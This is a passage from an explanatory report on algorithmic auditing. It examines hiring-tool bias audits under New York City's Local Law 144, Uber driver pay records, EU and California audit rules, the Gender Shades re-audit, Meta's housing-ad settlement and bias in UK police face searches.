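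The records also link the same person's applications to different employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3% (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues' estimate, which uses the rejection rates at the positions people applied to, was also lower than the observed figure. They attribute the excess to employers' reliance on one vendor, which reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. For comparison, they analysed data from the study that sent about 83,000 invented applications to large US companies, and found that rejections there looked independent.

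The comparison is weaker than it seems because the invented applicants in that study were designed to be equally appealing, so none were weak candidates whom every employer would turn down. Real applicants vary, and some would probably face repeated rejection even from employers who shared no software. The records can't show how much of the repeated rejection comes from these differences between applicants and how much from a shared vendor.

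The researchers had unusually good terms of access. Under the agreement, pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto the research, although the researchers had to keep proprietary company information confidential. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and want legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act.

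### Pay records that drivers requested from Uber

People can sometimes get a company's records without its consent, because data protection law in the UK and the EU lets anyone demand a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used this right to audit how Uber pays its drivers. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made the requests on drivers' behalf. In the UK, 258 drivers volunteered their data, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers also helped to choose the audit's questions.

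Uber used to keep a fixed 25% of each fare. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and it stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid. Some drivers suspected that Uber was taking a larger share, but Uber said its share had stayed stable.

The records partly supported both sides. Uber's mean share was still 25%, but its median share rose to 29%. The average also didn't show drivers how much the share varied between trips. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be larger on expensive trips, where drivers earned less per minute.

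Hourly pay also fell. If working time includes waiting for the next job, as a UK employment tribunal had ruled it should, average pay after inflation fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. On Uber's narrower definition, which leaves out waiting, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. These figures do not deduct fuel, insurance or other costs. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

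Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the fall in pay to dynamic pricing, because the number of drivers and the demand for rides changed in the same period. The change in Uber's share is easier to attribute, since the share could not vary when the commission was fixed. The sample is also small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and drivers who join such a scheme may be unhappier with their pay than most.

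A further claim, that dynamic pricing made pay unpredictable from drivers' past experience, is less convincing. The researchers trained models on one year's trips, tested them on later years, and scored them with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and below zero for one worse than guessing the average. Models trained on 2021 or 2022 predicted 2023 pay very poorly, as the claim would suggest. But a model trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, well after the change. Something disrupted the predictions for 2023, but older patterns were still useful for predicting pay in 2024.

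Uber still controlled the form of the data. Each driver's request typically produced 40 to 45 files, with no number to link a payment to its trip, so the researchers matched them by time. In February 2022 the field for the passenger's fare began to record something else, which left a year without usable figures on Uber's share of fares. Getting responses often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. Jobseekers in the UK or the EU could use the same right to request their scores from a hiring vendor, but they would first have to find out which vendor had scored them. An audit would also need requests from many applicants.

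## Reviews of bias audits required by law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on a hiring algorithm to have an independent auditor check every year how it treats different groups. Employers must post the results, so jobseekers don't have to gather the records themselves. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and several groups of researchers have studied how it works.

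### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The companies that build the tools have no duties under it, mainly because most of them are outside the city's jurisdiction. A tool counts only if it uses machine learning or a similar technique and the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by a person.

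Whether the law applies depends on both the software and how the employer uses it. For example, a company that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% needs an audit, but a company that uses the same tool with the weights reversed does not.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit doesn't cover disability or age. Many tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them, and for these the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone in the data.

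The median is a poor substitute for the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The women's impact ratio, calculated as the law requires, is 0.48/0.52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 14 men and 6 women, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.06/0.14, or 0.43.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative process, although the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but it is unclear whether violations are counted by tool, job posting or applicant.

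Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The idea was that the risk of losing applicants, bad publicity and lawsuits would discourage employers from using biased tools. This can work only if employers publish their audits and people can find and understand them.

### How many employers published an audit

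Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Null Compliance* a few months after the law took effect. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers as a jobseeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Through these searches and a follow-up email to employers, the researchers found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

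The students often gave up without finding an audit, after clicking through an average of 19 pages. Some employers put the audit in the footer of their website and others in a list of frequently asked questions, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Less than a third of the documents that students thought might be bias audits actually were bias audits, and none of those explained enough to help a jobseeker decide whether to apply. Even a clear audit would not have let jobseekers compare the algorithm with human recruiters, since no law requires employers to publish how their recruiters treat different groups.

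Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers needed an audit, so the 5% can't be read as a compliance rate. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the employers used a tool that the law covers, but only 9% if 200 did. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might also still be looking for an auditor, be hiding an audit, or have posted one where the students didn't look. Some employers might send their notices by post or email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for any jobs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether anyone has broken the law.

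The sample was also unusual because most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so they mainly offered professional jobs. Audits may be more or less common among employers of shop or warehouse staff.

Employers' accounts suggest that the definition excludes many of them. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. According to White, a lawyer quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, several clients put their audits aside after the final rules narrowed the definition, because they thought people were involved enough in their decisions. Some of them may have been right, but employers make this judgment alone, and rejected applicants have no formal way to challenge it.

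Other employers stopped using the tools because of the law. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had done the same, although the city had not yet penalised anyone. Dropping the tools doesn't necessarily reduce discrimination, because the recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software.

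### Which audits employers withhold

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups. The employer may simply have stopped using the tool, but it didn't reply when they asked.

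An employer has a reason to withhold a bad result, because a published ratio below 0.8 would help people suing it for discrimination. Such a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for a single violation, which is at most $547,500 a year.

Selective publication can make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Suppose that 100 employers each commission an audit of a tool, and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 30 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, but only 5 of the 50 with bad results do, then 30 of the 35 published audits (86%) show a ratio of at least 0.8. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers published selectively, because the evidence is mostly auditors' accounts of unnamed clients. But since it may have happened, nobody can use the published audits to estimate how fair hiring tools in New York are.

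### What auditors say about the work

For the companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most approved of the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One compared the law to the first pancake, which is always awful but has to be made before the others.

Auditors had constant trouble getting data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the records, and some vendors refused to release them or cited confidentiality agreements. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and took this as proof that they couldn't be biased. The rules forbid auditors from guessing these details, but interviewees said some auditors inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of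 the US population is. An audit based on that assumption can't measure how the tool treats women.

The rules also give little guidance on which records to use. One auditor said in an interview that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewee said they would never do this, but a reader of the published summary could not tell whether an auditor had.

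The interviewees disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the tool's success, but sets no qualifications. Some auditors also advised their clients on how to improve their results, and one said that working closely with a client on its data improved the audit. Others thought that anyone who gives advice is no longer an auditor, and pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had another department in their company do the audit and called it independent.

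An auditor who helps a client prepare will probably get better data, but is then assessing work they helped produce and hopes to sell the client more help. Two interviewees said that the extra consulting paid better than the audits. The industry also helped shape the rules. Groves and colleagues read 46 public comments on the draft rules and found that vendors asked for narrower definitions and more control over the audits. Civil society groups wanted to delete the phrase about tools that "substantially assist" a decision, but it stayed in the rules.

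Some auditors also reported benefits in the interviews. One said clients went from insisting that the data must be wrong to accepting that the tool had a problem. Others said the law had made companies write down what their tools do and discuss it with staff for the first time. These are auditors' impressions of their own usefulness, from the law's first six months. Some of the researchers had also taken part in the public comments, and at least two of them worked on Wright's study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

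### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports, which they divided into 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published one. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue, but the team released its data and code so that others can check the results.

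Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is a share of audits, whereas Wright's nine out of 386 is a share of individual ratios. Wright's reports had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance (9/386) of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of all reports of that size would contain at least one (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). The samples also differ, so the comparison is rough, but an audit with many groups can easily have one low ratio even when nearly all its ratios are high.

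Low ratios can arise by chance, so the 53% also doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. Suppose a tool treats everyone alike and selects half of all applicants, 40 of whom belong to a small ethnic group. About 8% of the time, it would select fewer than 16 of the 40 by chance, which would put that group's ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios in the sample came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women, where the groups are usually larger. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate below four-fifths of the White rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern. However, if employers withhold their worst audits, the true share with a low ratio is higher than 53%.

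Some of the audits could not have detected bias. The law allows audits to use "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports did. In at least one case, the auditor gave invented applicants scores from a random number generator, so the audit measured only random scores. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

Most reports (75%) used records of real applicants, but the law lets an auditor pool records from several employers and kinds of job. A reader often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Some audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for HireVue tools contained identical figures, probably because their data were pooled. A pooled ratio can look acceptable even when individual jobs have large gaps, as the pymetrics records showed.

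The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it can't exceed one. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above one, because the auditor had compared against some other group. Gerchick and colleagues also couldn't find the job in question for 62% of audits, or the date the employer first used the tool for 86%, although the law requires that date.

All this makes it hard to tell whether any tool improved. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those seemed to reuse data from the period the 2023 report covered. Without a version number, a reader who sees a ratio rise from 0.75 to 0.85 can't tell whether the vendor changed the tool, the auditor changed the sample, or different people applied.

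### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

The most serious problem with the published ratios is probably missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several audits they outnumbered those who had. The law requires the auditor to report the number of these applicants but excludes them from the calculation.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. Suppose that x applicants are of unknown group. In the worst case for a particular group, all x belong to it and the tool rejected every one. In the best case, all x belong to it and the tool selected every one. The group's true selection rate therefore lies between these limits:

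selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Take a group with 100 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 40. The most-selected group has a rate of 0.5, so the published impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. Now suppose that another 50 applicants didn't state their group:

- At the lower limit, the selection rate is 40/150 = 0.27, and the impact ratio is 0.27/0.5 = 0.53.
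- At the upper limit, the selection rate is 90/150 = 0.60, and the impact ratio is 0.60/0.5 = 1.2.

The published figure of 0.8 is thus compatible with a serious disparity against the group or with an advantage for it. (At the upper limit the group would itself be the most-selected, so an auditor following the law would give it a ratio of 1 and the other group 0.5/0.6, or 0.83.)

When the researchers applied this method to the audits that disclosed enough information, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. They acknowledge that assigning all the unknown applicants to one group is extreme, because the people who skip a question about race won't all belong to the same group. They also calculated the limits assuming that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. If the group in the example made up 40% of the known applicants, it would account for 20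 of the 50 unknown ones, and its ratio would lie between 0.67 (40/120 divided by 0.5) and 1.0 (60/120 divided by 0.5). On this assumption, 28% of the ratios in the audits could be below 0.8.

The milder assumption may be too generous, because people who expect discrimination may be less likely to disclose their race. Applicants of unknown race would then differ from the rest in a way that affects the ratio. For very small groups, such as Native Hawaiians, a few applicants of unknown race are enough to make the ratio meaningless.

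An auditor could narrow the range with data the employer already has, because the employer knows which applicants the tool selected even if it doesn't know their race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for the unknown group. If the tool selected 25 of the 50 applicants whose race is unknown, the worst case is that only the 25 it rejected belong to the group in question, which gives 40/125 = 0.32 and a ratio of 0.64. The best case is that only the 25 it selected do, which gives 65/125 = 0.52 and a ratio of 1.04. The range shrinks from 0.53–1.2 to 0.64–1.04, but the auditor would still need better records to tell whether the ratio is below 0.8.

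Some companies present these audits as proof of fairness, which critics call audit washing. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't say how many people were in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result in green. Local Law 144 doesn't define a pass, so auditors can set their own standard. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when most applicants' details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had reported a failure.

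### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller published the findings in December 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

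The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to technical experts at another city agency, but used neither.

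Nobody has tested these potential violations in a hearing, but the gap between one and 17 on the same documents is large. The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had put together, and all of them had published something. The review therefore covered the companies most likely to be complying and left out employers that needed an audit but never posted one.

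The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and few people complained. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even with a working hotline, a rejected applicant would seldom know that an employer had used a covered tool, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers obey the law. Wright and colleagues had thought that the department lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

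In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints and ask for demonstrations of tools. Timko and Schmidt add that it declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because handling complaints better won't help much if hardly anyone is in a position to make one. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law. The company stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement, as do law firms like DLA Piper.

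The department has since become more assertive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a city strategy for AI that stresses enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though most of the priorities it describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions. If the department wants to enforce Local Law 144, it could easily start with the 17 potential violations.

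Published audits were also supposed to have consequences under other laws. Workers who challenge a hiring method under the federal doctrine of disparate impact can use an impact ratio as evidence. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, criticizes the federal government's current attack on that doctrine. The attack could make employers more willing to publish a low ratio, since a federal investigation is less likely to follow, but it could also give them less reason to fix the disparity.

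*Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including New York, says that state and federal civil rights laws still forbid unjustified disparate impact and that a president can't repeal them by executive order. An employer in New York City that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 therefore still takes a legal risk.

### Audit rules in the EU and California

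The EU's Digital Services Act also makes companies pay for their own audits, but it gives the auditor more power and requires more of the company afterwards. Under Article 37, the largest online platforms and search engines must hire an outside organisation every year to check whether they comply with the Act. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

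| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays the auditor | The employer | The platform |
| What the auditor checks | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex | Compliance with the platform's duties under the Act |
| Verdict | None required | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| What follows a bad result | Nothing under this law | The platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why not |

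The last row shows the most important difference. A New York employer can ignore its audit, but a platform has to respond in writing to an unfavorable one, and the European Commission can read the response and open an investigation. The EU also decides which platforms are large enough to need an audit, so the problem of null compliance hardly arises because a company can't quietly exempt itself.

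Auditors in Europe have a harder question to answer, however. Anyone with the data can recalculate an impact ratio, but an auditor of a platform has to judge, among other things, whether it has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as threats to elections, and two honest auditors could disagree. The auditor's independence therefore matters even more, and the platform still chooses its auditor. Groves and colleagues note that the management consultancies that offer audits under the Act had stayed out of the New York market, so experience with one system hasn't carried over to the other.

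The EU AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk and puts the main duty on the developer, who must check that the tool meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Developers do this check, called a conformity assessment, themselves, without an outside auditor. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can need approval from an independent body. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools.

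Making the developer responsible avoids one of New York's main problems, because the developer already has the access that employers' auditors struggled to get. But a developer assessing its own product is in roughly the same position as the New York employers that had one department audit another. The developer also doesn't know who will apply to a particular employer or what cut-off the employer will choose, and either can create a disparity that wasn't there in testing.

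None of these laws licenses auditors. Groves and colleagues want an oversight body for algorithm auditors like the one that supervises the accountants of US public companies. AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a more limited step, in which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency and the public could report their misconduct to it. Such a register would let buyers and jobseekers look up complaints, though it wouldn't ensure that auditors were competent.

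Another California bill from the same year, SB 813, would in its original form have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer a defence in lawsuits over harm that the model caused. Neither bill became law that year. SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek outside review, which Local Law 144 does not. It would also have made certificates very valuable, and developers could have shopped around for the most lenient certifier unless the state watched the certifiers closely.

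## Before-and-after studies of what audits change

To find out whether an audit changed a system, someone has to repeat the same test. Ideally, they also run both rounds of tests on similar systems that nobody audited, to see how much would have changed anyway. Few people do either, and the hiring audits published in New York seldom allow even year-to-year comparisons. The best-known re-audit is a 2018 test of face analysis software.

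### The Gender Shades re-audit

In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test, in which products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had mislabelled the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. They ran the same photographs of parliamentarians through the latest versions of the three companies' products. They also tested products from Amazon, whose face recognition software police were using, and Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to the original study.

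The original researchers had followed a practice from information security, in which someone who finds a flaw in a product warns the maker privately and allows time for a response. They sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The companies had about seven weeks to prepare before The New York Times named them on 9 February 2018.

All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. The counts appear to start from the December warning. If so, IBM's new version came out the day before Buolamwini presented the study at a conference.

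| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap between worst and best group, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.52 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.71 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.50% | Not tested | 22.50 points |
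| Amazon | Not tested | 31.37% | Not tested | 31.37 points |

Microsoft went from mislabelling about 56 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the set to about four, a change too large to be explained by chance. The companies' systems did not become less accurate for other people. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly, and overall error fell by 5.7 percentage points at Microsoft, 7.7 at IBM and 8.3 at Face++. The companies therefore had a commercial reason to fix the problem once they knew about it.

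IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% in their re-audit. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. A company that measures its own improvement can change the scoring rule as well as the product, which is a good reason for the original auditor to do the second test.

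### Whether the audit caused the improvement

Several facts suggest that the Gender Shades audit led IBM and Microsoft to make real improvements. Both companies referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. Accuracy improved most for the group the audit had singled out. The companies didn't have the auditors' photographs, so they couldn't simply have trained their systems on the test images.

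But nobody assigned companies at random to be audited or left alone. The usual way to deal with this is to subtract the change among companies that weren't audited:

effect of the audit = change at the named companies − change at the unnamed companies

At the three companies named in the audit, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Estimating the effect of the audit means subtracting any improvement between 2017 and 2018 at Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name. The estimate would be 22.5 points if those two companies had not changed, and 12.5 if they had improved by 10 points. Nobody tested them in 2017, so the amount to subtract is unknown.

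Amazon and Kairos almost certainly improved less than the named companies. They averaged about 27% errors on darker-skinned women in 2018. To have improved as much, they would have needed an average error rate of about 49% the year before, which is about what tossing a coin would produce.

It is harder to show that Kairos and Amazon improved less because the original audit hadn't named them. Gender Shades chose its targets partly for their market share, while Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had engaged with the study and Amazon because of its police customers. The two groups of companies could have been improving at different rates for other reasons. Kairos also knew about the original findings, so the audit had reached it too. The audit probably caused much of the improvement, but the data can't show how much.

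The result is also based on a single set of photographs. The original paper contained enough detail for a company to build a similar set, as IBM did, so the new versions may do better on official portraits of politicians than on other pictures. The re-audit measured only how well the products label gender, so it doesn't show whether the companies' face recognition improved.

IBM responded to the problem by building a large data set called Diversity in Faces, using photographs from the website Flickr of people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition data set. Raji and Buolamwini count this among the risks of treating bias as a shortage of data.

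The companies also made changes that error rates do not measure. Microsoft set up a committee on AI ethics in March 2018, and IBM published a set of principles that May. The audit may have prompted these steps, which would mean that a test helped to produce principles, but the only evidence is the timing. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until federal law regulated the technology. Mass protests over racial equality had taken place in the United States by then, so the audit was at most one of several causes.

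### The settlement over Meta's housing advertisements

No regulator had ordered Microsoft or IBM to act. Meta, by contrast, changed how it delivers housing advertisements under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. Journalists and academics, some of them using paired advertisements, had already shown that its software skewed audiences by race and gender.

Meta had settled a similar case with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019. As Imana and colleagues recount, researchers later audited the advertising tools Meta had changed and still found demographic bias. The 2022 settlement went further by setting numerical targets.

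The targets use a measure called variance, which is unrelated to the variance in statistics. It compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible share is its share of all the advertisements, from any advertiser, that people in the target audience saw over the past 30 days. Its delivered share is its share of the times this particular advertisement appeared. The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring whether each is positive or negative:

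variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose that the shares for a housing advertisement are as follows:

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 13% | 2 points |
| White | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 20 percentage points, and the variance is half that, 10%. The formula halves the sum because moving an impression from one group to another reduces two differences, one in the group that loses it and one in the group that gains it. To match the eligible shares, Meta would have to show one in ten of these impressions to someone in a different group.

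The settlement required Meta to keep a given percentage of housing advertisements within each limit:

| Limit on variance | Advertisements shown at least 300 times | Advertisements shown at least 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

To meet these targets, Meta built software that repeatedly measures who sees an advertisement and raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. Meta knows users' gender from their profiles but estimates race from surnames and postcodes, which adds error.

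An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the Department of Justice had to consent to the choice. Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse its figures for each advertisement, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance. Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no advertisements of its own and received no cost data. It could therefore catch errors in Meta's arithmetic but could do little to check whether the figures Meta sent were true.

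Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the targets. The targets are based on impressions instead of people, so an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a gender variance of zero. They also give every advertisement equal weight, however many people see it. The researchers illustrated the possible effect with about 33,000 political advertisements, because Meta publishes data on those. If Meta exempted the largest 19% of them, as the race target for larger advertisements would allow, the exemption would cover 79% of all impressions. Meta could use this loophole, but there is no evidence that it did.

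### Testing Meta's remedy

To see what the system did in practice, Imana and colleagues ran the same advertisement twice, once with the system and once without. Meta requires advertisers to label housing advertisements, so they couldn't run real ones without the system. They instead used advertisements for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services, and labelled one copy of each as housing. They ran 36 pairs, half to study race and half to study gender, with a budget of $20 for each copy.

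The system met the settlement's requirements. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all of them, and to below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was mostly below 5% already, so there was less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the system on. This may make those advertisements look closer to the target than they were. But the estimate can't account for the whole result, because the system showed advertisements for very different products to racially similar audiences.

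The system also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. Most of the cost increase follows from the lower reach, because spreading a fixed budget over 9.8% fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, the system made the audience more equal while showing the advertisement less often to both groups.

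A landlord with a fixed budget would therefore reach fewer tenants, possibly including fewer Black tenants. One could still defend the settlement, because equal treatment has value even when it reduces reach. But the loss may be avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, for less money.

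Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without the system. The company, technology and advertisement were the same each time, so the legal obligation is the most obvious explanation for the difference. But the comparison covers only one advertisement and three audiences, and Meta may have had other reasons to apply the system more weakly.

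### Face searches by UK police

When a public body is audited, the people who commission the test are often the ones who would have to act on the results. UK police can compare a picture of a suspect, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, a public research institute, to test the search software.

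The laboratory found that if a suspect's photograph was in the database, the software returned it over 99% of the time. But the software also wrongly matched people who weren't in the database, at rates that differed widely by race. The journalist Quinn reports false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Their national council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later, the council reversed the order because forces had complained that the software was producing too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

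At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. Police lost many useful leads if most of the missing ones were correct, but avoided wasted work if most were wrong. The percentages can't be used to tell which happened, because they count correct and wrong leads alike. The forces had a real operational concern, but to justify the lower threshold they would need to show how many of the extra leads identified the right person.

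The public learned of the results in December 2025, over a year after the police chiefs. Even the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had heard about the bias only the week before. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office. UK public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality in their work, but outsiders could not use that duty to challenge a decision they didn't know about.

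When it published the results, the Home Office said that trained staff check every match and that the police had reissued the guidance for doing so. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the software, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, they found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead, not evidence, and that some did too little to confirm a match before acting on it. These failures are serious because the human check was the main protection while the biased software stayed in use. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody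 knows how many people the police questioned by mistake.

As a longer-term fix, the Home Office selected a new algorithm from the company IDEMIA, and the same laboratory tested it with a similar method. The Home Office says police can use it at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. If so, police will no longer have to choose between reducing the bias and keeping their leads, although a laboratory test can't show whether investigators will check the matches properly.

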